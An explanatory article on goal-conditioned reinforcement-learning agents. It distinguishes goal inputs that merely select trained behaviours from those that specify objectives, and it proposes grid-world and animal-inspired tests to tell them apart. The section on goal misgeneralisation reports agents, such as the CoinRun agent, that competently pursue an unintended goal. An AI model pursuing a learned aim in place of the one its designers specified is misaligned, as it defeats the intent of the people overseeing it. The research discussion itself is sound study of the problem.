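# Goal inputs: choosing among trained behaviours or setting an objective

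## Agents that take a goal as an input

Some artificial agents receive a goal along with their observations of the world. A robot arm gets the coordinates where a block should end up, a simulated ant in a maze gets the spot it should walk to, and a household robot gets a written instruction. The part of the input that specifies the goal is called the goal input. Engineers wanted it so that one trained system could do many jobs. It has since attracted people who want to understand and control AI systems, because a goal in a known part of the input looks like one a person could read.

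### Policies, rewards and goals

At each step, an agent of this kind receives a description of the current situation, the state s, and picks an action a. It picks using a rule called its policy, written π(a | s), which gives the probability of each action in that state. In current systems the policy is usually a neural network, a large formula with many adjustable numbers, called weights, that are set during training.

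Agents are mostly trained by reinforcement learning or imitation learning. Kaelbling, Littman and Moore (1996) described reinforcement learning as learning behaviour "through trial-and-error interactions with a dynamic environment". After each action the agent receives a number, the reward, and training adjusts the weights so that the policy collects more reward over a whole attempt. Imitation learning uses recordings of a demonstrator doing the task, and training adjusts the weights to bring the network's actions closer to the demonstrator's.

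Either way, the designer's goal shapes the agent's training but is not part of what the agent observes. Colas, Karch and colleagues (2020) point out in their survey, *Autotelic Agents with Intrinsically Motivated Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, that an ordinary agent receives rewards for its steps but has no access to the function that computes them. A policy trained to fetch keys observes the room but gets no input identifying keys as the goal. Anything it has learned about keys is stored in its weights.

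A goal-conditioned policy π(a | s, g) picks an action a from the current state s and a goal g, so the same network in the same state can act differently when g changes. In *Do Better Goal Representations Improve Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning?* (Sakib, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026), the goal is a state to reach, and the agent receives a reward of 0 on reaching it and −1 at every other step. Each step of delay multiplies a reward by a factor γ, slightly below 1, so an agent that spends T steps on the way collects −(1 − γ^T)/(1 − γ) in total. With γ = 0.99, the total is about −9.6 for ten steps and −18.2 for twenty. The quickest route to g therefore gives the highest total, whichever g the agent has received.

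Colas and colleagues classify many of the forms a goal can take. The simplest is a choice from a list, encoded as N switches of which exactly one is on. In one such system, the switches stood for objects in a game, such as guitars and keys, and the agent earned its reward by reaching the matching object. Coordinates are richer, since they can specify a target position for a block or for the agent itself, and training can score an attempt by the remaining distance. An image can show the finished state. A sentence can express conditions that no single picture captures, such as "Open the yellow door after you open a purple door". Vision-language-action models, which are robot policies that map camera images and a written instruction to movements, take goals in this form. A goal can also be a set of weights β₁ … β_N on different rewards, in which case the agent maximises that mixture rather than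 trying to reach a particular state. Some agents take a single number, the score they should finish with.

Colas and colleagues describe all these forms as having the same two parts, a compact code for the goal and a function that measures how well the agent has achieved it. The policy receives only the code. The function scores the agent's attempts during training, and the network has to learn from those scores what each code stands for. The network can therefore learn what its goal input means only from the trained goals, the ones the agent met during training.

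### Why researchers wanted one network for many goals

The idea goes back at least to *Learning to Achieve Goals* (Kaelbling, 1993), which studied agents whose goal changes while they operate. Standard methods of the time, such as Q-learning, which estimates the long-term reward of each action in each state, could handle the problem but made no use of its structure. Kaelbling's DG-learning algorithm carried knowledge from one goal to another and beat Q-learning in a moderately large artificial world where actions had partly random results. Discussing her work under the heading *Hierarchical Distance to Goal*, the 1996 survey by Kaelbling, Littman and Moore observes that a learning module often sits inside a larger agent. Another part of that agent decides where to go next, so the module has to receive the goal as an input.

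Different goals can require the same knowledge. In a building with fifty rooms, the routes to the kitchen and the study both run through the hall, and an agent that learns a separate policy for each room learns about the hall fifty times. The Horde architecture (2011) kept a separate value function for each goal, which estimates the long-term reward to expect from a given state, and updated all of these functions from the same experience. *Discovering Temporal Structure* (2025), an overview of hierarchical reinforcement learning, says this shared structure leads to the next step, which is to replace the separate functions with one that takes the goal as an input.

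*Universal Value Function Approximators* (Schaul, Horgan and colleagues, 2015) adds the goal as an input to the value function, so that V(s) becomes V(s, g). The method can be pictured as starting from a table with a row for every state, a column for every goal, and an observed value in each cell. It first factors the table into a short vector for each state and each goal, such that a state's vector and a goal's vector together give back the value in their cell. It then trains a mapping that produces the state's vector from s and the goal's vector from g. Because the mapping works from the goal's description, it can also produce a vector for a goal that had no column in the table. Schaul and colleagues showed that such a function can generalise to goals it had not seen. Much of the later work on goal-conditioned agents rests on the hope that an agent which has practised enough goals will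 also manage goals it has not practised.

Hindsight relabelling reduced the number of attempts needed to train agents that take a goal as an input. If a robot tries to push a block to A but pushes it to B, training can relabel the attempt as a successful example of pushing a block to B. Colas and colleagues credit this technique with a dramatic gain in how much an agent learns from each attempt, and with much of the recent interest in the field. Sakib and colleagues use it to train agents entirely from old recordings, and the trained goals are states that appear in those recordings.

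### A goal in a known place

People who worry about what AI systems are after came to the goal input from a different direction, by asking how to tell what an ordinary trained network aims at. One option is to inspect its weights, but results there are mixed. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two artificial tasks, then trained classifiers to tell from the raw weights which task each network had learned. The classifiers failed. The paper's explanation is that many different weight settings serve the same goal, so goals "are not directly encoded". These were toy networks that sorted data points, so the failure is weak evidence about larger systems.

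In a more recent and more successful experiment, described in *Same Fix, Different Weights* (2026), researchers pasted the weights of small game-playing networks into a prompt and asked Claude, Anthropic's language model, which Atari game each had learned. Claude had no tools and no list of candidates. It named the game for three of the four networks, identifying Pong in five of five attempts, Freeway in five of five and Breakout in four of five. The Breakout result is slightly less convincing because Breakout was also Claude's most frequent answer overall, given in 9 of 28 runs on trained networks. Claude's correct answers relied on which actions the output layer distinguished and which few bytes of console memory had unusually large weights. Claude then had to recall what those bytes mean in a famous game. That is impressive, but identifying the game a network plays falls far short of identifying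 what the network pursues inside it.

The other option is to watch the agent, but *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) argues that behaviour alone cannot show whether an agent is pursuing a goal. An agent crossing a grid may miss its target because it is mistaken about where the walls are, even though its moves are sensible given that belief. To check for this, the researchers decoded a map of the grid from the internal activity of the language model GPT-OSS-20B and judged its moves against that map.

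A goal input looks convenient because an observer can read the goal at a known place and an operator can change it there. In the comments on the forum post *Goals selected from learned knowledge*, its writer argues that people represent their goals explicitly in a way that language models do not, and that such representations could make it easier to understand and control what a system will pursue. People who hope to read or edit a goal this way speak of a "goal slot". Some want to find one inside networks built without a goal input. *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment*, for example, proposes retargeting a network's internal search.

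Nate Soares, who writes about AI alignment, has used the phrase "goal slot" but does not claim that every practical AI system must be neatly organised around one objective, with a slot for the designer's objective. He expects the first human-made minds to be roughly the opposite, a tangle of interacting parts from which nobody could separate out a goal. He thinks that even building a system with something close to a stable goal slot would require a deep understanding of how cognition works. A goal-conditioned policy has a goal input by design, but this does not show whether the rest of the network is organised around the goal it receives.

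### When the learned aim differs from the intended one

*Goal misgeneralisation* occurs when an agent keeps its skills in a new setting but uses them to pursue the wrong goal. An early demonstration, and still the standard example, comes from Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They used CoinRun, a platform game introduced in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018). The character starts at the far left, and the only source of reward is a single coin at the far right. After training, Langosco and colleagues moved the coin to random places. The agent still dodged the obstacles competently, but it generally ran past the coin to the end of the level. Getting the coin and going right had earned the same reward during training, and the agent had learned to go right. When the researchers made the wall at the end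 permeable, the agent walked through it and kept going all 114 times, which showed that it had not learned to reach the wall either. The problem shrank sharply when 2% of the training levels had a randomly placed coin.

Others have reproduced the effect. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) also found that scattering the training coins over the last fifth of the level was enough for the agent to find coins anywhere. *CoinRun* (2023) shows that the score alone can mislead, because an agent that ignores the coin still often runs into it. A standard agent collected the moved coin in 59.13% of levels, but a baseline agent did so in 55.50%.

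Later research examines which goals a given course of training produces. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained 108 maze agents to reach one object, or to reach one object and then, in a second stage of training, another. They then let the agents choose between pairs of objects that mostly differed from their training goals. A single score per object predicted which of two an agent would favour in about 90% of held-out pairs, and preferences from the first stage of training survived the second. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) reports that agents misgeneralised less when training concentrated on the levels where they fell furthest short of the best possible result than when it maximised the average result over random levels.

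The CoinRun agent received only the screen image, and adding a goal input would not necessarily have made it pursue the coin. If every training level included the sentence "get the coin" but the coin stayed at the right-hand end, a policy that ignored the sentence and ran right would still earn full reward, so training would not correct it. An observer who relied on the goal input would predict that the agent would go to the coin, and would be wrong once the coin was moved.

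The notation π(a | s, g) also doesn't guarantee that an agent makes much use of the content of g. Colas and colleagues note that a set of entirely separate policies, plus a code that selects one of them, fits the same definition. Even agents that do reach their goals may use little of that content. Sakib and colleagues described each goal by its distances from a set of landmarks, then corrupted the distances until far-off goals were ranked roughly in reverse. In a large maze, this lowered success by about 5 or 6 points out of 100, too little to distinguish from chance, whereas better information about the agent's own position raised one method's success from 32 to 84. The corruption stayed fixed throughout training, so each goal kept its own code, and perhaps the policies needed little more than to tell the goals apart. A label would serve for that as well as a description. The goal input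 alone doesn't show which of the two an agent has been using, so one has to examine what the agent does with it.

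## Two things a goal input can be

A goal input that works as a label is a behaviour selector. It only picks one of a limited set of routines that the agent learned in training, and the routine then runs without further use of the goal's content. A goal input that works as a description is an objective specification. The agent steers towards whatever the content describes, even for goals and circumstances absent from training.

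In a small example, an agent moves one cell at a time on a 10-by-10 grid, starting in column 5, row 5. It succeeds if it stops on the goal cell. The goal input holds the coordinates of that cell, so there are 100 possible goals, but training uses only the four corners as goals.

### Behaviour selectors

Suppose the agent has learned four routines, ρ₁ to ρ₄, one for walking to each corner. In general there are K of them. The goal input is a selector if some map c assigns each goal a number from 1 to K such that, in every state,

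π(a | s, g) ≈ ρ_c(g)(a | s).

The agent in effect looks up the goal's number and follows the corresponding routine, which does not take the goal as input. Two goals with the same number therefore produce the same behaviour. The ≈ sign allows for small differences, since a trained network rarely gives exactly the same probabilities for two different inputs.

K must be smaller than the number of goals, or the definition excludes nothing. With one routine per goal, every goal-conditioned policy fits the formula, because ρ₁ can simply be whatever the agent does for goal 1, and so on. (A network that has practised all 100 cells may really work like this, as a lookup table, which is one of the cases in between.)

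Training on the corners doesn't determine what c does with the other 96 cells. If we generously assume that it sends each goal to the nearest corner, the agent succeeds on 4 of the 100 goals. Along each axis, the distance to the nearest edge runs 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 4, 3, 2, 1, 0 and averages 2, so over both axes the agent ends 4 steps from the goal on average. If c sent the untrained goals to random corners, the agent would end 9 steps from them on average.

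Engineers also build selectors on purpose. In *Unifying Goal-Conditioned RL and Unsupervised Skill Learning via Control-Maximization*, Modirshanechi, Eysenbach and colleagues (2026) analyse agents that first learn a set of skills an observer could tell apart by watching. A map f from goals to skills then turns these skills into a goal-conditioned policy, π_g(a | s) = π^skill_f(g)(a | s), which is the selector formula with an equals sign. They point out that learning more skills may not improve goal-reaching if the map rarely assigns goals to the new ones. On the grid, a fifth routine that stops in the middle adds one success if c maps the middle cell to it.

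### Objective specifications

To define a specification, one needs a standard for how well the agent pursues each goal. Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, provides one, building on the definitions in *General agents contain world models* (2025). A goal φ here is a condition on the whole course of events, such as reaching a certain cell, or reaching one cell and being in another at the next step. A goal-conditioned policy is δ-optimal for a set of goals Φ if, for every goal φ in Φ and every starting state s,

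Pr(φ | π_φ, s) ≥ (1 − δ) · max_π Pr(φ | π, s).

The left side is the probability that the agent achieves φ when φ is its goal input. The maximum on the right is the highest probability that any policy could reach. With δ = 0.1, the agent's probability must always be at least 90% of that maximum, so the agent can meet the condition even for a goal that is hard for every policy.

One of Cifuentes's examples is a row of five cells. A move left works with probability p_L, a move right works with probability p_R, and a failed move leaves the agent where it was. Moving outwards from either end cell puts the agent back in the middle. The goal is to reach an end and then be in the middle at the next step. An agent that always moves left achieves this with probability p_L, and one that always moves right achieves it with probability p_R. If these are 0.8 and 0.9, always moving left is near-optimal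 at δ = 0.2, where the threshold is 0.72, but narrowly fails at δ = 0.1, where the threshold is 0.81.

This definition isn't enough on its own, because the corner selector satisfies it with δ = 0 if Φ contains only the four corners. It also covers only a single world with fixed rules, and a specification should still work when the world changes. So a goal input is an objective specification, for a set of goals and a set of environments, if the policy satisfies the inequality with a small δ for every goal in every environment, and both sets are wide and include members absent from training. For goals that aren't simply met or missed, the expected reward that g describes replaces the probability.

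Researchers have long used the requirement about changed circumstances to study animals. *The syntax and semantics of goals* (2026) suggests that perhaps the hallmark of goal-directed behaviour is that goals combine with knowledge of the world to guide behaviour flexibly. For example, a runner who wants to avoid injury starts to stretch after learning that stretching helps. Experimenters use the same property to tell goals from habits. They move the water in a maze, and if the rat soon stops going to the old place, they count this as evidence that it represented a goal.

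We can partly choose how wide to make the sets, but they can't include everything. *World Models in Pieces* (2026) proves that no agent can keep a non-trivial guarantee uniformly over a universal set of goals. Anyone claiming that a goal input is a specification therefore has to state a range, such as all 100 cells on any grid with up to ten blocked cells, or nobody could check the claim.

### Blocking a corridor

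On the open grid, an agent with a selector and an agent with a specification can behave identically on the trained goals. Both walk to whichever corner the goal input gives, perhaps by the same route, and both succeed in all four attempts, so an observer could not tell them apart from a record of these attempts.

Now suppose the learned route to the top-right corner runs right along row 5 and then up column 10, and someone blocks the cell in column 10, row 7. The selector's routine walks up to row 6, pushes against the block and stays there. The agent with a specification steps left into column 9, goes up past the block and reaches the corner. Even if it doesn't notice the block until it reaches row 6, the trip takes 12 steps instead of 10.

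A selector can also get round a blocked corridor, though. Its routine still receives the current state, and if the training grids sometimes contained blocked cells, the routine may have learned to go round them. Blocking the corridor then doesn't distinguish a selector from an agent with a specification, so one has to change the goal as well. Suppose the goal is now column 8, row 9. Both agents go round the block, but the selector stops on the corner, 3 steps from the goal, while the agent with a specification stops on the goal. Flexibility about the route is therefore weak evidence by itself that an agent has a specification, since a well-trained routine can also be flexible.

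### How much of the goal reaches behaviour

A selector's actions can carry only a limited amount of information about the goal. One bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely, and picking out one of 100 equally likely cells takes log₂ 100, or about 6.6 bits. In a selector, the goal affects behaviour only through the number c(g), so the actions can carry no more information about the goal than c(g) does.

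*InfoBot* (2019) applies this rule, the data processing inequality, to agents that get their goals through a deliberately narrow channel. The inequality is I(A; G | S) ≤ I(Z; G | S), where I is mutual information, the number of bits that one variable gives about another, and Z is the middle link of the chain. *The Variational Bandwidth Bottleneck* (2020) credits van Dijk and Polani (2011) with an earlier information measure of which parts of a goal are relevant.

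If the middle link is a number from 1 to K, it can hold at most log₂ K bits. With four routines, the limit is 2 bits, which the nearest-corner map reaches because it sends 25 goals to each corner. The map discards the other 4.6 bits before the agent moves, so an observer who sees the agent walk to the top-right corner can only narrow the goal down to 25 cells.

Modirshanechi and colleagues prove that, for their skill-based agents, the goal and the agent's behaviour share exactly as much information as the chosen skill and the behaviour do. Making each skill more reliable therefore can't raise the maximum amount of shared information, which grows by one bit each time the number of skills doubles. A skill that always stops in the same place can serve only one cell, so covering the grid's 100 cells takes 100 such skills.

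An agent whose behaviour carries only 2 bits can't be pursuing 100 different cells, but one whose behaviour carries all 6.6 bits might still be using a table of 100 memorised routines. The surroundings can also cause a low figure.

*Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) shows that the information events give about a person's goal can't exceed the influence that the person's actions have on those events. An agent shut in a cupboard therefore reveals almost nothing about its goal, whichever kind of goal input it has. The paper also distinguishes two ways a goal can stay hidden. Different goals may lead to the same behaviour, or different behaviours may lead to outcomes that look alike. A selector loses information in the first way, so watching it more closely doesn't help reveal its goal.

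### Inert inputs

A goal input can also be inert, meaning it has little or no effect on behaviour. A grid agent trained only on the top-right corner could end up always walking there, whatever its goal input, just as a CoinRun agent could ignore an instruction to get the coin. This is the selector formula with K = 1, which gives log₂ 1 = 0. The table compares the three agents on the open grid.

| Goal input | Corners reached, of 4 | Cells reached, of 100 | Average miss in steps | Bits of the goal in behaviour |
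|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inert (always top right) | 1 | 1 | 9 | 0 |
| Selector (nearest corner) | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| Specification | 4 | 100 | 0 | 6.6 |

A goal input can be inert even when the training goals vary a great deal. Zhou, Dong and Kao (2026), in *An Informational Curse of Horizon in Goal-Conditioned Policy Learning*, argue that a policy learns to use its goal only if knowing the goal helps to predict the right action. Hindsight relabelling can undermine this, because the further ahead the relabelled goal lies, the less it may help to predict the next action. On a grid, a goal one cell to the right determines the next move, but a goal five columns right and five rows up leaves two equally good first moves. Similarly, three objects can be put in place in up to six different orders with the same final arrangement, so knowing that arrangement gives little help in predicting which object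 to pick up first.

Policies trained on distant goals are usually tested on distant goals too, which are harder anyway, so the effect of training distance is hard to isolate. Zhou and colleagues avoided this by using a planner that had access to the best route and always gave the policy a subgoal at the same short distance. Policies trained by imitation still did much worse the further away their training goals had been. The decline was smaller for policies trained by reinforcement learning, and its size depended on the method.

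The researchers also measured how much the chosen action shifted when they slightly changed the goal or the state. Training on distant goals made the policy less sensitive to the goal and more sensitive to the state, even when the goal was close by. They acknowledge that this is a local measure and doesn't estimate the mutual information. When they trained a policy to respond to the state as a policy trained on short distances did, its sensitivity to the goal recovered, and success on a three-cube task rose from 4% to 30%. A goal input can therefore be partly inert, and an agent that misses its goal may have been responding only weakly to it.

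### One network per room type

*Bayesian Relational Memory for Semantic Visual Navigation* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2019) describes a navigation system whose goal input is literally a selector. An agent in a simulated house, which it sees from its own viewpoint, has to find a room of a given type, such as the kitchen or the garage, out of eight types. An earlier system used a single network that took the room type as an input. Wu and colleagues instead trained a separate network for each type and ran the one that matched the target. They say they chose this design because there were few targets, and they report that it worked better than the single network, though they give no figures for the comparison.

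In the notation above, K is 8, each network is a routine ρ, and c is a plain list pairing each room type with its network. The goal input carries at most 3 bits. None of the eight networks could respond to a ninth target, such as a laundry room. Wu and colleagues assumed a fixed list of room types and left unseen types to future work.

The researchers trained the networks in 200 houses and tested them in 50 others with new layouts. Used alone, the networks found the target in 13.1% of attempts within 300 steps and 22.5% within 1,000, compared with 7.2% and 13.0% for random movement. This modest gain came mostly from targets close to the starting point.

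Wu and colleagues therefore added a planner that kept track of which room types were probably near each other and chose which one to head for next, revising its choice every ten steps. This raised success to 23.1% and 41.1%. In one attempt to leave a house, the planner ran the "outdoor" network and then the "garage" network, and both failed. It lowered its estimate that the garage was near the outdoors and ran the "living room" network, which succeeded. It then ran "outdoor" again, and the agent got out. The planner made the agent much more flexible about how to reach a target, but it could only switch on one of the same eight networks at any moment.

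When the researchers replaced the networks with a hand-written controller that moved reliably towards nearby targets, the success rate within 1,000 steps rose to 88.6%, so most of the failures had come from the routines.

### Capability, obedience and the number of goals

Whether an agent is a selector is separate from how capable it is. Suppose that an agent heads for whatever cell its goal input gives, but stops one step short half the time. On the four corners, it succeeds half as often as the selector. Its misses are still near the goal, wherever the goal is, while the selector's misses are near the corners. The formal definition doesn't fully separate capability from following the goal, because a less reliable agent needs a larger δ. One can treat δ as a measure of competence and check separately whether the agent's results follow the goal.

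Obedience is also separate from this distinction. A selector may do exactly what its operator wants for every goal in its repertoire, and an agent that understands any goal may decline to pursue some of them. A grid agent could also read every goal correctly and then walk to its mirror image, so that column 3 becomes column 8. It would miss the requested cell for all 100 goals, yet its behaviour would still carry all 6.6 bits of information about the goal. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues prove that, in general, shuffling which goal leads to which outcome leaves the information unchanged, even if every goal then goes unmet. An operator who discovered the mirroring could enter column 8 to get column 3, but no such correction would get the corner selector to a cell in the middle of the grid.

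The number of goals also doesn't determine which kind of goal input an agent has. An agent that selects among trained routines might have ten thousand of them, and an agent that can only be sent to the four corners of a grid might work out a new route on any grid. When the list of goals is that short, the agent has trained on all of them, so only changes to the environment can provide evidence.

This limits what one can learn from showing that a goal input affects behaviour. Modirshanechi and colleagues call a policy consistent if the agent never does better at a goal when told to pursue a different one. The corner selector is consistent, because no other instruction would have got it to column 3, row 7 either. They also define goal sensitivity, the average gain from giving the agent the right goal rather than a random one. Over all 100 cells, with success counted as 1 and failure as 0, this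 is 0.99 for the specification, 0.03 for the selector and 0 for the inert input. Over the four trained corners, the selector and the specification both score 0.75, the highest possible score there, so testing only the trained goals would not distinguish them.

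## Tests that tell the two apart

Psychologists faced a similar problem long before anyone built goal-conditioned agents. A hungry rat trained to press a lever for food may press it to get the food, or it may press out of habit, so that the sight of the lever triggers the press and the food no longer matters. The two kinds of rat behave alike under their training conditions, just as the selector and the specification do on the four corners.

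### Goals and habits in animals

Adams and Dickinson (1981), in *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, separated goals from habits by changing what the food was worth to the rat. They trained hungry rats to press a lever for one food and gave them a second food whether or not they pressed. They then gave one group an aversion to the food it had worked for, and a control group an aversion to the free food. When the rats got the lever back, with no food delivered, those averse to the earned food pressed less than the controls. Both groups had an aversion to one of the foods, so a general reluctance to eat can't explain the difference. A later check confirmed that the two aversions were about equally strong.

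Psychologists call this procedure outcome devaluation. As de Wit, Kindt and colleagues (2018) explain in *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits*, pressing should drop straight away only if the rat knows that pressing brings this food and can judge the food by its current needs when deciding whether to press, neither of which a habit requires.

The test has to run without food, because otherwise a rat pressing from habit could learn to press less after the first few unpleasant pellets. *Stimulus control of habits* (2023) reports an experiment in which rats learned to press one of two levers depending on which signal was present. Some of them then acquired an aversion to the sugar pellets they had been earning. These rats pressed as much as the controls when no pellets came, but less once pressing brought pellets again. They chose the right lever for each signal in both tests. These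 rats have something close to a behaviour selector, since the signal determines the response, which then runs regardless of the outcome's value to the rat.

Adams reported in 1982 that rats given a little training pressed the lever less once the food had lost its value, while rats given a lot of training kept pressing for food they no longer wanted. Several later rat experiments had the same result, but not all did. A common explanation is that a goal-directed system and a habit system share control of behaviour, and that repetition shifts control towards the habit system.

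A second test, contingency degradation, changes the link between the action and the food but not the food's value. *The degraded contingency test fails to detect habit induction in humans* (Molinero, Martínez-López and colleagues, 2025) describes a version in which responding now prevents a reward from arriving. An animal that presses to get the reward should stop, while one that presses out of habit should continue.

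Researchers expected people to form habits with practice too, and in 2009 Tricomi and colleagues found that they did. Sixteen people practised pressing keys for snacks on one day and fifteen practised for three days. Everyone then ate their fill of one snack, and the three-day group was more inclined to keep pressing for it. However, de Wit and colleagues failed in five attempts to show that more training makes people's behaviour more habitual. Two of the attempts repeated the snack task. In another, 74 students learned to press a foot pedal to avoid an electric shock to the left or right wrist, with one group practising twice with each signal and the other 33 times. The experimenters then disconnected the electrodes on one wrist and told the students that this wrist was safe. In the nine trials that followed, the longer training did not produce stronger habits.

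Molinero and colleagues found that contingency degradation didn't detect habits in people either. Some newer methods have worked. *A novel free-operant framework enables experimental habit induction in humans* (2023) used a game on participants' phones and found that habits grew with training, although the most engaged players were more likely to stay goal-directed even though they practised more. *Naturally disengaging control to reveal habits* (2025) reports inflexible responding within a session of about an hour. Its researchers had to exclude roughly half the participants in one experiment and 30% in another, and they had not yet checked the task against real-life habits.

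The length of an agent's training is therefore not a reliable guide to whether it has learned goals or habits. De Wit and colleagues also point out that a person may fail a devaluation test because of strong habits or because of weak goal-directed control. People with compulsive disorders often keep responding for outcomes that have lost their value, and researchers had taken this as a sign of strong habits. Since extra practice did not produce the same failure in healthy people, weak goal-directed control may explain it better. An artificial agent that fails a test can likewise be running a fixed routine or pursuing the goal badly.

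### Changing the goal and the world

A devaluation test for a goal-conditioned agent needs a goal or a circumstance that was absent from training, just as devaluation put the rat in a situation it had never practised in. The most obvious test, changing the goal input to see whether the behaviour changes, is not enough, because a selector has learned to switch between trained goals and passes easily. For the grid agent, changing the goal from the top-right corner to the bottom-left one is like turning on a different signal for the rat.

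Novel goals can lie between the trained ones or beyond them. If the agent was trained on the four corners of the 10-by-10 grid, a goal in column 8, row 9 lies between them. Testing a goal beyond the trained range requires a larger grid, say 12 by 12. The goal should not be the new corner, because a routine that walks right and up until it hits the walls would end there anyway and look like a success. A goal in column 11, row 9 avoids this. Failing beyond the trained range doesn't show that an agent is a selector within it, since a network may steer well towards any column up to 10 and still mishandle the number 11.

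A recombination test uses a goal whose parts were each trained, but never together. Suppose training uses only the ten cells on the diagonal, from column 1, row 1 to column 10, row 10. The agent has then seen every column number and every row number, but never column 3 with row 7. Either number alone identifies the cell in training, so a policy can succeed while reading only one. Given column 3, row 7, a policy that reads only the column will stop in column 3, row 3, and one that reads only the row will stop in column 7, row 7. The same test works for instructions. A robot trained to put the red block in the bowl and the blue block on the plate can be told to put the red block on the plate.

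Blocked routes and changed dynamics are the counterparts of contingency degradation. As in the corridor example, a blocked cell works best in combination with a novel goal. An example of changed dynamics is swapping the effects of the left and right moves. The routine for the top-right corner moves right whenever the agent is short of column 10, so after the swap it would pin the agent against the left-hand wall. An agent that steers towards the corner and detects that its first step went the wrong way can reverse its moves and arrive in 12 steps instead of 10. It can detect this only if its input includes what happened after its recent moves, so a policy that receives only its current position and a goal can't adapt in this way, whichever kind of goal input it has.

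Opening a shorter route distinguishes the agents without making either of them fail. Suppose that, during training, a wall filled column 8 except for a gap at row 1. From column 5, row 5, the way to the top-right corner goes down, through the gap and up again, which takes 18 steps. If the tester opens a second gap at row 5, the shortest route falls to 10 steps. An agent following a fixed routine still takes 18, while one pursuing the objective takes the shorter route. Both reach the corner every time, so they differ only in path length. The test works only if the objective includes speed, as it does when each step reduces the reward, because an agent that only has to arrive eventually has no reason to take the shortcut.

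Impossible goals are harder to interpret. If no policy can achieve a goal, the highest achievable probability is 0, so every policy satisfies the inequality that defines a specification, even one that stands still. The test gives a prediction only if the agent has a graded objective, such as getting as close as possible, or some way to report that the goal is out of reach. If the goal is column 15, row 3 on the original grid, an agent that minimises distance should stop at column 10, row 3, while the nearest-corner selector would go to the bottom-right corner. An agent can also be trained to report failure, so the impossible goals in the test must differ from any that it practised rejecting.

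The table gives the predictions for the grid agents. The selector here has fixed routines that it learned on ordinary grids.

| Test | Selector | Specification | What can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal between trained ones (column 8, row 9) | Stops on the top-right corner, 3 steps away | Stops on the goal | A large enough set of routines may include this cell |
| Goal beyond trained ones (column 11, row 9 on a larger grid) | Stops on the old or the new corner, 2 or 4 steps away | Stops on the goal | The network may misread numbers it never met |
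| Recombination (column 3, row 7 after training on the diagonal) | Stops on a diagonal cell | Stops on the goal | Two selectors, one for columns and one for rows, would also pass |
| Left and right swapped | Gets pinned against the wrong wall | Corrects itself after a wrong step | The agent may have no way to notice the swap |
| Blocked route | Gets stuck, or goes round and stops on a trained corner | Goes round and stops on the goal | A flexible routine passes if the goal is a trained one |
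| Better route opened | Takes the old route, 18 steps | Takes the new route, 10 steps | The objective may not reward speed |
| Impossible goal (column 15, row 3) | Completes a trained routine | Gets as close as it can, or reports the problem | The agent may have practised rejecting such goals |

### What the agent does when it misses

Real agents rarely match either column perfectly, and they often fail tests like these. We then learn more from what an agent does when it misses the stated goal (its failure profile) than from the number of failures.

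Suppose that the nearest-corner selector and a clumsy agent, which heads for the right cell but usually stops one short, each succeed on 4 of the 100 cells. Practice at stopping accurately would fix the clumsy agent but wouldn't help the selector. An observer can predict where each will stop, but not from its success rate alone. Recording only success or failure gives at most one bit of information per attempt, while recording the cell where the agent stopped gives up to 6.6 bits.

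An agent that attempts the stated goal but fumbles it probably lacks skill, while competent completion of another trained task suggests that the goal input selects among trained behaviours. The CoinRun agent is a familiar case of the second kind, since it dodged every obstacle on its way past the coin. If an agent completes the same task whatever the goal input, the input has no effect. Agents also freeze or wander, which is weak evidence either way, because unfamiliar inputs can disrupt any network.

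Test goals should lie well away from every trained goal, or a clumsy attempt at column 9, row 10 may end on the corner by accident. The agent's misses should also be compared with those of an untrained agent moving around the same grid. This is a fairer baseline than random stopping places, because walls tend to trap a badly controlled agent in corners. If an agent stops on a corner in 30 of 40 misses, that looks decisive against the one or two expected from random stopping places, but the walls may account for many of the 30. Finally, the profile should be broken down by type of goal, because an agent may fall back on a trained task only when it can't make sense of the goal, for instance when an instruction contains an unknown word. In that case its goal input isn't a selector for every goal.

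### Would the policy change if its consequences changed?

These tests rely on judgements about what counts as an attempt. Two proposals formalise parts of that judgement. In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) count a system as an agent if it would adopt a different policy when its actions had different effects. A rock that happens to fit a pipe blocks the water as well as any device, but it is not an agent by this definition because it would not change if the pipe were wider.

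Their example is a mouse in the middle of three squares, choosing whether to go left or right. Because of ice, it ends up on the side it chose with probability p = 0.75 and otherwise slides to the other side. The cheese is on the right with probability q = 0.9 and otherwise on the left. If the mouse chooses right, it gets the cheese with probability

pq + (1 − p)(1 − q) = 0.675 + 0.025 = 0.70,

and if it chooses left, with probability 0.30. The difference between the two is (2p − 1)(2q − 1), so the better choice flips whenever p or q alone crosses 0.5. If the experimenter moves the cheese so that q = 0.1, a mouse that wants cheese should go left. If the experimenter instead changes the ice so that p = 0.25, it should also go left, and if both change, it should go right again. A mouse that always goes right does as well as possible in the original set-up and fails when either number changes.

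Kenton and colleagues add a step that finds what the agent wants for its own sake. Suppose the mouse's position no longer affects whether it gets the cheese. If the mouse still adapts to changes in the ice, it cares about position itself. If it stops adapting, position was only a means of getting cheese. They prove that such experiments identify which variables are decisions and which are goals, under assumptions that include an agent that always responds optimally and an experimenter who can set any relationship between the variables. The result also depends on which variables the experimenter includes. If the model leaves out the cheese, the mouse's position will appear to be its goal.

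The mouse has to find out about the change before it chooses, perhaps by learning over repeated trials. For this reason, Kenton and colleagues say that a trained reinforcement-learning policy will generally not be an agent by their definition. Its weights no longer change, so it can't adapt, but the policy together with its training process can. Likewise, if engineers retrained a selector after every change to the grid, the whole system would pass, but the selector alone would not. A policy with fixed weights can still pass if the change shows up in its input and it responds suitably, as in the swapped-moves test.

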